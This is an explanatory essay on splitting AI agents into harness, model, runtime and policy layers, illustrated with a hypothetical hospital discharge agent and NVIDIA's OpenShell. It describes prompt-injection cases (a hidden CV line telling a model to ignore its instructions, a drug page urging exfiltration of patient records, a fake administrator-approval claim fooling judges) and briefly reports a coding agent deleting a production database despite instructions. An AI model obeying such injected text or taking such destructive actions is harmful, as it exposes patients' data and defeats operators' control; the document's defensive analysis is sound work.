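# Separating agent, model, runtime and policy layers, and routing sensitive work between local and external AI models

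## The four layers and the path of a request through them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also open files, query databases, read web pages and send messages. The model chooses most of these steps during the task.

An organisation that wants to use agents for sensitive work can write one program that contains both the agent and its safety rules, or it can divide the work among separate parts: a harness that runs the agent, a model that proposes actions, a runtime that confines them, and a policy engine that decides which ones to allow. It also has to decide where the model runs. A *local model* runs on hardware the organisation controls, while an *external model* runs on another company's machines, which the organisation reaches over a network. Law or contract may restrict where some data,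 such as health records, can go, so an organisation that uses both kinds of model needs a *router* to choose which model receives each request.

An imaginary hospital uses an agent to draft discharge letters, which record a patient's stay, diagnosis and further treatment. The agent reads the patient's record, looks up drug guidance on the web and writes a draft, which a doctor corrects and signs. Real hospitals have built similar systems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on the premises, inside the hospital's Epic record system. In the five months after it opened to the whole hospital, 1,028 people used it. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports on three open-source models run locally to write German-language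 notes from a Swiss hospital's records. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a London project that instead used OpenAI's GPT-4 within a secure data environment.

### What each part does

The *model* reads a context, which is all the text in one call to it, and produces more text. That text can include a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a format that other software can parse. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". Another program has to act on the request.

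That program is the *harness*. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four elements that must all operate during the task: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's context; and controls, such as limits and checks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming agents, are well-known harnesses. The hospital's harness would be a smaller program with two tools, one to read a patient's record and one to fetch a web page.

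The *runtime* is the environment in which the harness and its tools execute. It controls access to files, processes, networks and credentials. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the caller is allowed to use it; the hospital's record database requires one. A runtime is often a *sandbox*, which the *Sandbox* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a restricted environment that keeps software away from every system resource except those it is authorised to use. The usual guide to how much to authorise is *least privilege*. Under NIST's *least privilege* definition, each user or process gets the minimum access its task requires. For the discharge agent, that could mean read access to one patient's record for the length of the task, and no permission to change a prescription.

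The *policy engine* applies written rules to decide whether to permit a requested action. NIST's *Glossary* for network security distinguishes it from the *enforcement point*, which holds up the request and carries out the engine's decision to grant, deny or revoke access. A common place for an enforcement point is a *gateway*, a server where software can check and log calls to tools or models as they pass through. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists more than a dozen gateway products, most of which sit between a harness and its tools. It also describes policy engines inside the harness process and in the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, processes and network connections.

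### One discharge letter, step by step

A doctor types: "Draft the discharge letter for the patient in bed 12."

The harness assembles the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context contains in OpenAI's programming agent: general instructions, the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask the user for permission, the current folder, and finally the user's message. The hospital's harness does much the same, but its instructions cover the format of a letter instead of code.

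The router picks a model before any model reads this text. The hospital has a local model and a contract with an external provider, and its rules require anything about a named patient to go to the local model, so the router forwards the context there.

The model returns a tool call that names the record-reading tool and gives the patient's number as the argument. Nothing has accessed the record yet, and the call is only a few lines of text in the harness's memory.

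An enforcement point holds the call and sends the policy engine the name of the tool, the patient, and the person on whose behalf the call is made. One of the hospital's rules lets an agent read records from the ward of the doctor who started the session. Bed 12 is on that ward, so the engine returns "allow". If the model had produced the number of a patient in another ward, the engine would have returned "deny", and the harness would have put the refusal into the context instead of a record.

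The runtime then executes the call. The database needs a credential, and there are several ways to supply it. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic recommends running a proxy (a program that relays requests) outside the agent's environment and having it add the credential to the request as it passes through. The agent can then use the database without holding the credential.

The harness appends the returned record to the context and calls the model again. The context now shows that the patient takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has poor kidney function, which can affect the right dose. The model proposes to fetch a page from a national drug reference. This request falls under a different rule, a list of permitted websites. The reference is on the list, so the runtime connects to it and returns the page.

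That page is the first text in the context that came from outside the hospital, and it brings the risk of *prompt injection*, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies. He calls this form indirect because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something the system will later process. The attack works because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. In the hospital, a hidden line in the page might tell the model to copy the patient's details into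 the address of the next web page it fetches. The resulting tool call would have the same format as any other and arrive at the same enforcement point.

If the page is harmless, the third call to the model produces a draft letter and no tool call, which ends the loop. The harness then shows the draft to the doctor.

The web lookup could instead have run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs some tools this way, including web search. When a developer enables such a tool, the model can search, read the results and search again before any response reaches the customer. If a hospital used an external model this way, its policy engine could check the model call that started the searches, but not the individual searches before they ran.

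### What each model call carries

The discharge letter took three calls to the model, and each call after the first included everything from the previous one. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface does not keep the conversation between requests by default, so the developer sends all of it each time. Bolin describes the same practice in Codex, where every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one.

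Some invented but plausible sizes illustrate this for the hospital. They are in tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, and they leave out the tool calls themselves, which are small. The fourth call happens because the doctor reads the draft and types, "Make the second paragraph shorter."

| Model call | New material | Size of new material | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool list, doctor's request | 3,000 | 3,000 |
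| 2 | Patient's record | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | Drug guidance page | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | Draft letter, doctor's new request | 1,000 | 16,000 |

The session contains 16,000 tokens of material, but the harness has sent 45,000, including the patient's record three times. If a task starts with *c* tokens and every round adds *m* more, then *n* calls send a total of *nc* + *mn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, as Bolin acknowledges. Providers reduce the processing with prompt caching, which reuses computation from an earlier call when the new prompt starts the same way, but a harness that works as Codex did when Bolin wrote still sends the repeated text.

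The request in the fourth row is difficult to route for a hospital with two models. The doctor's new request contains no name, diagnosis or drug, so a router that examined only that sentence could reasonably pick the external model. The whole record would then leave the hospital along with the request. Data that the agent read early in a session can leave in a much later, seemingly unrelated call.

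A harness can sometimes avoid resending the full context, but only because the provider has kept the context from earlier calls. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes a persistent connection over which a harness sends only the new items, because OpenAI's servers hold the earlier context in memory. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, message threads, in which a conversation expires five minutes after the last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Neither feature helps when a session moves from a local model to an external one, because the external provider has no earlier context. Even when a session stays with OpenAI, its *WebSocket mode* instructs developers to resend the full context if the server no longer has the earlier response and the customer has chosen not to store it.

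A model call usually resends much of the accumulated context, but harnesses shorten it when it gets too long for the model. Codex does this by replacing the conversation with a smaller set of items that represents it, a step called compaction. The compacted version of a discharge case is still likely to include the diagnosis.

### Layers as roles

The four layers are roles, and they don't map one-to-one to products. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* says of its own layers that one product may combine several roles, and a deployment may split one role across several services. Claude Code is a harness, but its permission rules do a policy engine's job by allowing a tool call, blocking it or holding it for approval, and one of its modes does a runtime's job by running shell commands in a sandbox. In Codex, the sandbox that the harness describes to the model applies only to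 Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, OpenShell combines a runtime, a policy engine and a router, and starts the agent inside them.

Sources also use the terms for these layers differently. NVIDIA counts policy as part of the runtime, and has separate layers for packaging, coordinating several harnesses and serving models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses "runtime" for the harness itself and includes the choice of model in it. "Policy" also has another meaning in machine learning. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a policy there is an agent's behaviour, defined as the probability that it takes each possible action in a given situation. The policies in a policy engine are instead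 access rules that people write.

### The same agent as a single program

The hospital could build all of this as one process. The instruction never to send patient data outside would be a sentence in the prompt, perhaps backed by a few lines of code. The two tools would be functions in the same program, and the database password would be stored in its settings. When the model generated a call to read a record, the program would run the function directly. Any check on the call would run in the same process, with the same access to files and passwords as the rest of the code.

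Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's first design for a hosted service for long-running agents, which put the harness, session log and sandbox in a single container, a package that isolates software from the rest of a machine. This let the agent edit files directly, and engineers didn't have to design connections between services. But code the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment.

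Anthropic later moved the harness out of the container, and the harness now calls the container like any other tool. Anthropic also put access keys for outside services in a vault, and a proxy fetches the right key when the model calls a tool that needs one. For code repositories, the setup process uses the key while it prepares the sandbox, so the agent can send and receive changes without handling the key.

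## The argument for separating the layers

Anthropic's redesign moved the keys to a place that code written by the model could not reach. The general argument for designs like this has four premises:

1. A language model will sometimes propose an action that its operator has forbidden, through its own error or because of an injected instruction.
2. A safety rule inside the agent may not stop that action, because the model can disregard an instruction, and code running with the agent's access can alter or avoid a check.
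3. A check outside the agent can stop the action, provided that every action passes through it, the agent cannot change it, and people can verify that it works.
4. The organisation can describe the harm it fears as actions that such a check can recognise in time.

The argument is that a component separate from the model and the harness should decide which actions go ahead. Most of the reasoning behind it is older than language models.

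### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. An agent that has read a hostile web page poses much the same risk, because it has an account and tools, and a stranger may be directing it.

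The panel's remedy was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson argued that if the monitor is too large for this, nobody can know that it makes every check correctly.

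Anderson applied the tests to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. GCOS III as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and attackers in several exercises had broken into it.

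The study also explains why testing by attack cannot replace a sound structure. When skilled attackers fail to break in, the owner learns only that they found no flaw. The same limit applies to an agent that has resisted a thousand prompt injections.

The single-program version of the hospital's agent fails all three tests. Any code in the process can skip the check by using the stored password to query the database directly, and it can also change the check. If the ban on sending out patient data is a sentence in the prompt, the model applies the ban. The European university hospital runs Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, and nobody can test it on every possible combination of record and web page.

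The separated version does better. Only the proxy holds the database credential, so the agent cannot read a record without passing the proxy's check. The agent also cannot change the rules, because they are on a server where it has no write permission. The ward rule compares two facts, the doctor's ward and the patient's, so a tester can work through the combinations.

Even so, it doesn't fully pass. If the hospital uses an external model with built-in web search, the individual searches don't go through the hospital's check. The ward rule also depends on the proxy, the operating system underneath and the list of who works where, and a modern operating system is far larger than the one Anderson thought too big. Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has identified its users correctly. The hospital can realistically claim to meet the tests for one path, such as reads of patient records,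 and should name that path in its claim. NVIDIA similarly advises builders to state exactly which paths a security claim covers and what it assumes.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege. The principle of *complete mediation* extends the always-invoked test to start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also calls for caution in reusing an earlier decision, because a stored "allow" may be out of date if, for example, a doctor has moved to another ward while a session is open. Under *fail-safe defaults*, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. If someone leaves the drug reference off the hospital's list of permitted websites, a doctor will soon complain, whereas nobody might notice a hostile site missing from a list of banned ones.

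Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reports that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". An external check for agents depends heavily on the latter two.

### Guiding and enforcing

NVIDIA's 2026 version of the argument is the rule "Above proposes; below decides", where "above" means the model and harness and "below" means the runtime and its policy. *Behavioural controls*, such as training and system prompts, influence what an agent tries to do, while *infrastructure controls* limit what it can do, whatever it tries. NVIDIA considers both necessary but gives final authority only to the infrastructure.

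On this view, a harness is poorly suited to enforcing safety guarantees. Developers design harnesses to be modified, sometimes by swapping core functions as plugins, so a harness cannot reliably prevent changes to itself. Its safety logic also relies on assumptions about how models behave, which go out of date as models improve. NVIDIA therefore wants the runtime to start first and the harness to start inside it. If the harness called the runtime as a tool, the agent could choose not to call it. Anthropic's redesigned service does call its container as a tool, so by NVIDIA's standard its safety depends on the model having no other way to run code.

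NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this layered design. Its table of the agent stack uses the company's own products as examples in three of its five layers, including OpenShell in the layer with final authority. The article presents no measurements of how much harm such a boundary prevents. But its core reasoning is Anderson's, and a researcher at another company has reached a similar position.

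*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, IBM Research, 2026) distinguishes soft enforcement from hard enforcement. Soft mechanisms rely on a model, so they succeed only with some probability, while hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees. Baracaldo calls a rule that exists only as a request in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

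Some rules can only have soft enforcement. For instance, there is no deterministic test for whether a chatbot is flattering its user, so Baracaldo accepts probabilistic methods there. In this account, it is a mistake to rely on the prompt alone for a precise rule that a hard mechanism could enforce, such as the hospital's ward rule. Including that rule in the prompt as well would do no harm, and might mean fewer of the agent's requests are refused.

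### Changing one layer without rewriting the others

Supporters also claim that separation makes systems more flexible, an argument made about operating systems in the 1970s. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) described the kernel of an operating system for a machine at Carnegie-Mellon University that could join 16 minicomputers. They wanted people to be able to build and try out different operating systems on top of it. They argued that existing systems were hard to adapt partly because their designers had failed to separate *mechanism* from *policy*. A mechanism is a means of doing something, such as refusing access to a file, and a policy is a decision about when to do it. In their words, "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". In a 1975 paper on the same system, Levin and colleagues described a kernel made almost entirely of mechanisms. The few policy decisions left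 inside it settled conflicting requests for physical resources.

NVIDIA similarly promises that organisations using agents could replace a model or harness without redefining the control layer below. Baracaldo describes the usual design, in which the policy engine's rules are kept in their own store so that staff can update them without changing the application. The hospital could then replace Qwen with another model without changing the ward rule, because the rule mentions only doctors, patients and wards. If the rule were a sentence in the prompt, staff would have to check whether the new model followed it as reliably as the old one.

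Hydra is an imperfect precedent for NVIDIA's stack, however. Wulf and colleagues put policy above the kernel so that users could change it, whereas NVIDIA puts policy below the agent so that the agent can't change it. Wulf and colleagues also rejected strict hierarchical layering for the system as a whole because, in their view, it leads to a "most privileged" component that owes its power only to its position. A runtime with final authority over every agent in an organisation is open to the same criticism.

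The way the hospital writes its rules also affects how easily it can swap parts. Suppose a new harness comes with a command-line tool that the old one lacked. A rule about the record-reading tool does not cover a shell command that queries the same database, but a rule enforced at the database does. In *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, Huang (2026), the head of an AI consultancy, recommends writing rules about effects as well as particular calls. Huang's example is an agent that may not send external email but can use a tool that causes another system to send it. A more capable model may also find a route that the old one never tried, so the hospital could keep the text of its rules after an upgrade but would have to repeat its tests.

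### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The argument assumes that an organisation can define the harm it fears in terms a check can recognise in time. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of this for any mechanism that monitors a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of the past but no information about the future, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

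Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if every sequence of steps that violates it includes a step after which no possible continuation can satisfy the policy. The monitor has to stop the program just before the first such step.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks any message the program tries to send.

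The hospital can use the same design for its two models. When the agent reads a patient's record, the monitor marks the session with a *session label* and from then on refuses any call to the external model. This would stop the doctor's later request, "Make the second paragraph shorter", from carrying the record to the external provider. If the hospital applied the rule to all outgoing traffic, the monitor would also block the lookup of apixaban guidance, which happens after the agent reads the record. The hospital would then need an exception for the guidance website or a local copy of its pages.

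Such a rule depends on how it defines sending. Schneider pointed out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and that the definition must include them all. For an agent, these might include requesting a web address that contains data, submitting a crash report, or calling a remote service that shortens long contexts.

The exception for the drug website illustrates a type of policy outside Schneider's class. A request for the apixaban page may reveal to the website's operator that a patient at the hospital takes the drug. Whether information has flowed from the record to the website depends on whether the agent would have requested a different page for a different patient. The monitor can't determine this because it observes only one run, and the answer requires comparing several possible runs. In practice, monitors meant to prevent information flow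 enforce a stricter rule, such as no web requests after reading a record, which also blocks some harmless actions.

A monitor also cannot enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. If the policy is that every patient gets a discharge letter, a delay of any length is not a definite violation, because the letter could still arrive. A 24-hour deadline would define when a violation occurs, but the monitor could not prevent it, because it cannot stop time or write the letter.

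*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) extends this theory to agents, whose actions are often irreversible. In Ray's model, a *gate* allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. A gate cannot enforce, for example, a policy that every payment must later be confirmed. Some older monitors could enforce it by holding the payment until the confirmation arrived. A gate has to decide at once, so it risks either allowing a payment that is never confirmed or blocking one that would have been.

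Sometimes an organisation can avoid the problem by reversing the order of events. For example, a hospital gate could not enforce a rule that a doctor must sign each letter at some point after it goes out, so the hospital could require the signature first and have the gate block unsigned letters.

Ray also proves that if a gate can reliably look up the facts a policy refers to, it can enforce any safety property whose relevant history fits the gate's kind of memory. The ward rule qualifies. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is different because someone, or in an automated system usually a model, has to judge whether a text contains personal information. Such a judge has a *miss rate*, the share of violations it lets through, and a *false-block rate*, the share of acceptable actions it stops. For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between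 the two rates that no combination of judges using the same information can beat.

To measure the trade-off, Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Of these, 35 were attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything, mostly because each calibration used only about half of the 35 attacks, too few for the method to certify such a low rate. The instructions also lacked the context that a deployed judge would have, so the numbers are a poor guide to error rates in a hospital.

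Ray's last theoretical result bears on Anderson's demand for a mechanism that people can fully verify, because the rules need verifying as well as the engine. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can test whether a counter is zero, no program can work out for every set of rules whether those rules will ever forbid anything. A program can work this out for a more limited language, which can still express a spending cap for each recipient or a ban on sending after a user revokes access.

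### Whether layers multiply protection

Supporters of layered defence often point out that an attack must get past every layer. Huang makes this point about prompt injection. An extra layer helps less if it fails in the same cases as the others.

Suppose the model proposes a forbidden action in 1% of tasks, and the policy check would miss a forbidden action in 2% of tasks. Harm requires both failures in the same task, so its probability is 0.01 times the share of the model's errors that the check misses. If the two failures are independent, that share is 0.02 and the probability of harm is 0.0002. If the check misses every error, the share is 1 and the probability is 0.01, the same as with no check.

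| Share of the model's errors that the check misses | Probability of harm per task | Expected cases in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 50 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 100 |

All four rows are consistent with the same two headline rates. Ray uses a standard inequality to bound the chance that several judges miss the same violation. For two failures with probabilities *p* and *q*, the joint probability lies between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. Here that range is 0 to 0.01. Testing each part separately cannot show where in the range a system falls, so an organisation has to test the check on the model's actual errors.

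The gap widens over many tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 tasks is about 1% when the probability per task is 0.0002, and about 40% when it is 0.01.

The 2% figure is harder to interpret for a fixed rule, because the rule always gives the same answer to the same request. Its miss rate is the share of situations it doesn't cover, and an attacker who finds one of those situations can use it on every attempt.

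The layers can fail together for several reasons. The most obvious is using the same model as both agent and judge, which Baracaldo advises against because one injection may affect both. Baracaldo counts a model as a single layer, however much training and prompting it has had. Using different models helps less if they all read the same hostile text. When Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the judges' input, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The same words might also lead the agent to propose the action.

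Fixed rules can also share a weakness with the model. If the hospital's list of patients and wards is wrong, and the harness copies it into the context, the model and the policy engine will make the same mistake. If one person writes both the prompt and the rules, an omission in one is likely to appear in the other.

A refusal can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a strict gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. The gate still clearly improved security. In a larger run of 949 episodes per condition, it cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, though it blocked 78% of calls and task success fell from 25% to 18%.

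These results favour a check that uses information the attacker cannot alter. If the hospital has money for one more control, looking up the doctor's ward in the staff register will probably add more protection than having a second model read the same web page.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the policy engine, in the lower layer, doesn't receive the agent's reason for wanting a record. On a ward with 30 patients, the ward rule lets an agent that needs one record read the other 29. Schneider made a related complaint that rules written in an operating system's vocabulary of files and processes often only approximate what people want.

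One reply is to give the engine more context. Huang proposes giving each task a token that records its goal, the data it may touch, a budget and an expiry time, so that later checks can refuse anything outside that scope. A classification model turns the user's request into the structured description of the goal, though, so the decision again depends on a model that can make mistakes. The hospital could avoid this by having the doctor select the patient in the record system and limiting the session to that patient's number. That works for a discharge letter, but it would be much harder for an agent investigating an unusual infection across many patients, because nobody can list the relevant records in advance.

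An allowed action can also do harm. The agent may follow every rule and the letter may still give the wrong dose of apixaban. An injected instruction may get the agent to put a patient's details into the URL of another page on the permitted drug website. Huang gives the example of an agent with permission to read a customer database, where ordinary access rules can allow it to copy the whole table as well as look up one record.

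Tighter limits on volume and destination reduce this problem but do not remove it. NVIDIA recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but Huang warns that too many requests train reviewers to approve without much thought. To keep a wrong dose out of the letter, the hospital relies on the model's accuracy and on the doctor who corrects and signs it. Separating the layers improves neither, so the case for infrastructure controls is no reason to spend less on behavioural ones.

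The rules themselves may be wrong, as NVIDIA concedes, and a deterministic engine then repeats the error every time. Separating the policy layer makes a single wrong rule easier to find and correct, because it is written in one place instead of scattered across prompts and code. But organisations have many rules, and they can conflict. In Baracaldo's example, one policy stops an agent from sending email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact when a user may be at risk of self-harm.

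Adding monitors cannot resolve such a conflict. Schneider showed that monitors working together enforce the conjunction of their policies, which means an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it, so one mistaken refusal blocks it. Blocking a discharge letter does little harm, because the doctor can write it by hand. In an emergency department, a refusal to open a patient's chart could be fatal. Baracaldo notes that healthcare systems may therefore include "break-the-glass" rules, which let a treating doctor override the normal limits in specific circumstances.

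The remaining objection is that separation creates more interfaces to attack. Someone has to authenticate, configure and update each connection between parts. Huang argues that every interaction between secure parts needs its own threat analysis unless designers work out how those parts combine. A gateway that holds credentials for many agents is also a more valuable target than any single agent. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned that any mechanism many users share could pass information between them.

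Defenders of separation can reply that a single program contains the same interactions as function calls, with no boundary where anyone could check them. This reply is persuasive for the hospital's agent, which needs only three narrow connections, to the record database, the web and the models. It gets weaker as an organisation adds gateways and runtimes from different suppliers, each with its own rules and credentials.

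## How separated stacks are built

An organisation that separates the agent, model, runtime and policy layers must decide which process starts first, where to keep the keys and who may change a rule. NVIDIA describes its choices in the manuals for OpenShell, the open-source runtime it launched in March 2026. Microsoft does the same in an engineering account of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services.

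A manual is good evidence of the software's intended behavior and default settings, but it can't show that the software resists attack. An engineer's account of a failure shows that the failure can happen, though not how often, and the company chooses which failures to publish. Neither kind of source includes measurements of the same agent with and without the controls.

### Starting an agent inside OpenShell

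At launch, NVIDIA called OpenShell's central design decision "out-of-process policy enforcement". A developer types one command, and OpenShell creates a sandbox and starts the unmodified harness in it.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell first prepares a container or virtual machine and an unprivileged user account. Software inside then confirms that it has no administrator powers and that the Linux kernel supports the necessary restrictions. The *supervisor*, a component that enforces the network rules, verifies this boundary before it allows a new process to launch. That process limits its own access to files and to system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, before it loads any harness code.

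In May 2026, NVIDIA described the supervisor as running inside every sandbox and launching the agent as a restricted child process. By October, NVIDIA (2026) described it as "completely separate to the sandbox". Both designs are out-of-process, but the later one better meets Anderson's requirement that no program can tamper with the monitor, because an agent that broke its restrictions in the May design would have been in the same container as the process enforcing them.

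Under Docker, a common system for running containers, the sandbox has no network connection except a private channel to the supervisor, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still cannot bypass the supervisor. On Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, this barrier depends on a network plugin that the operator supplies, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that the plugin enforces the rules.

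### A policy for one discharge letter

OpenShell refuses every outbound connection unless a policy entry matches the destination, the port and the program making the connection. For web traffic, an entry can also restrict the method (the type of request, such as GET to retrieve something or POST to send it) and the path (the part of the address after the site's name). The supervisor evaluates the rules with Open Policy Agent, an existing open-source policy engine.

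The hospital could limit each session to one patient by creating a policy for each letter. The record system would check the doctor's ward, because OpenShell's rules have no field for it, and then write the patient's number, here 48213, into the policy file. The example below follows NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* and assumes that the harness's two tools are small compiled programs. A working version would also need an entry for the local model.

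```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /app]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  patient_record:
    endpoints:
      - host: records.hospital.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /patients/48213
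    binaries:
      - path: /app/read-record
  drug_reference:
    endpoints:
      - host: drugs.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /guidance/*
    binaries:
      - path: /app/fetch-page
```

The first part gives the agent its working folder and a temporary folder to write in, and lets it read the system's own files. Landlock, a kernel feature, enforces this. With `hard_requirement`, the sandbox does not start if it cannot apply one of the file rules. By default, it may skip the rule and record a warning.

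Suppose the model requests the patient's record. The program `read-record` sends a GET request for `/patients/48213`, with a meaningless placeholder in place of the database key. The supervisor finds an entry that matches the destination, port and program. It then decrypts the request and finds that the method and path match too. It can decrypt the request because OpenShell installed its own security certificate in the sandbox at startup. Before adding the real key, the supervisor checks a separate list of addresses where that key may be sent. The record system is on the list, so the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.

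Suppose the drug page contains a hidden instruction to fetch the record of patient 48214, and the model follows it. The request's destination, port and program still match, but no rule allows its path. The supervisor returns an error that describes the violation, and the request never reaches the database.

This refusal depends on the line `enforcement: enforce`. The default is `audit`, under which the supervisor logs the violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to learn what traffic the agent produces, then switching to `enforce` once the rules look right. A hospital that forgot to switch would release the second patient's record and only log the violation.

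### What the rules can distinguish

The drug-reference rule still allows a leak through the permitted website. The asterisk matches any characters, including further slashes, so the supervisor would forward a request for `/guidance/apixaban-patient-48213-kidney-failure`. The hospital could list exact pages instead, but it would then have to update the list whenever a doctor needs to look up a drug that isn't on it.

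Rules about programs have a similar weakness. An entry can match the program that makes a connection or any program that launched it. If the hospital listed its harness instead of the two small tools, every script the harness started could use the harness's permissions. If the tools were Python scripts, the supervisor would identify both as the Python interpreter and couldn't tell them apart. OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of each program on first use and blocks the program if it later changes, but this doesn't protect against a program altered before its first use.

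The patient-level rule works only because the patient's number is in the web address. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool calls, and there the number is in the call's arguments instead. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell can allow or block an MCP tool by name but does not yet check its arguments. An agent allowed to use a record-reading tool could therefore read the records of every patient the tool could reach. On a direct database connection, the supervisor checks only the destination, port and program. In either case, the database itself would have to limit the agent to one patient.

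### Changing the rules

To change a sandbox's file or process rules, staff have to destroy it and create another, but they can change its network rules while it is running. When they do, the supervisor closes connections that began under the old rules, so the new rules apply to the next request. This partly addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about stale permissions, but someone still has to notice when a doctor changes wards and update the rules.

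If the supervisor receives invalid network rules, by default it refuses new connections until valid rules arrive. An operator who puts availability first can keep the previous rules in force instead. This setting applies to every sandbox under the same gateway, which is OpenShell's name for the service that manages sandboxes and distributes policies. A hospital would therefore need separate gateways to use different settings for discharge letters and emergency charts.

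When an agent tries an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to an operator, who can add the destination to that sandbox's rules. The approval lasts as long as the sandbox exists. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature, off by default, that lets the agent draft the new rule. The refusal includes instructions for where to send a proposal, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. The agent can read the reason for a rejection and try again with a narrower rule. NVIDIA tells reviewers to base approval on the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as context. This is sensible because an agent manipulated by a hostile web page may write a convincing explanation.

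Reviewers may also find it hard to see everything a combination of rules permits. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes a *policy prover*, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits the organisation has set. If it doesn't, the prover gives a specific action that would exceed them. For example, the hospital could prohibit agents from writing to the record system and test each proposed policy change against that limit. The proof covers the permissions as the prover models them. It doesn't show that the supervisor enforces them correctly or that the limit is a good one.

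OpenShell also keeps an audit log. Each entry for an outbound connection includes the destination, port, program and decision, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026). If the policy advisor is on, the log also records proposals, approvals and reloaded rules. An investigator could work out who widened a policy and when. But if patient details leaked through the permitted drug website, the log would show the connection as an ordinary allowed request.

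### NemoClaw and the work of upkeep

OpenShell does not come with a particular agent. NemoClaw, a distribution that NVIDIA released alongside it, packages OpenShell with a supported harness, model settings and a starting policy. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* says that NemoClaw replaces neither the runtime nor the harness. A hospital with its own harness could use OpenShell directly, as NVIDIA does in a worked example that combines Pi, an open-source harness, with a local model.

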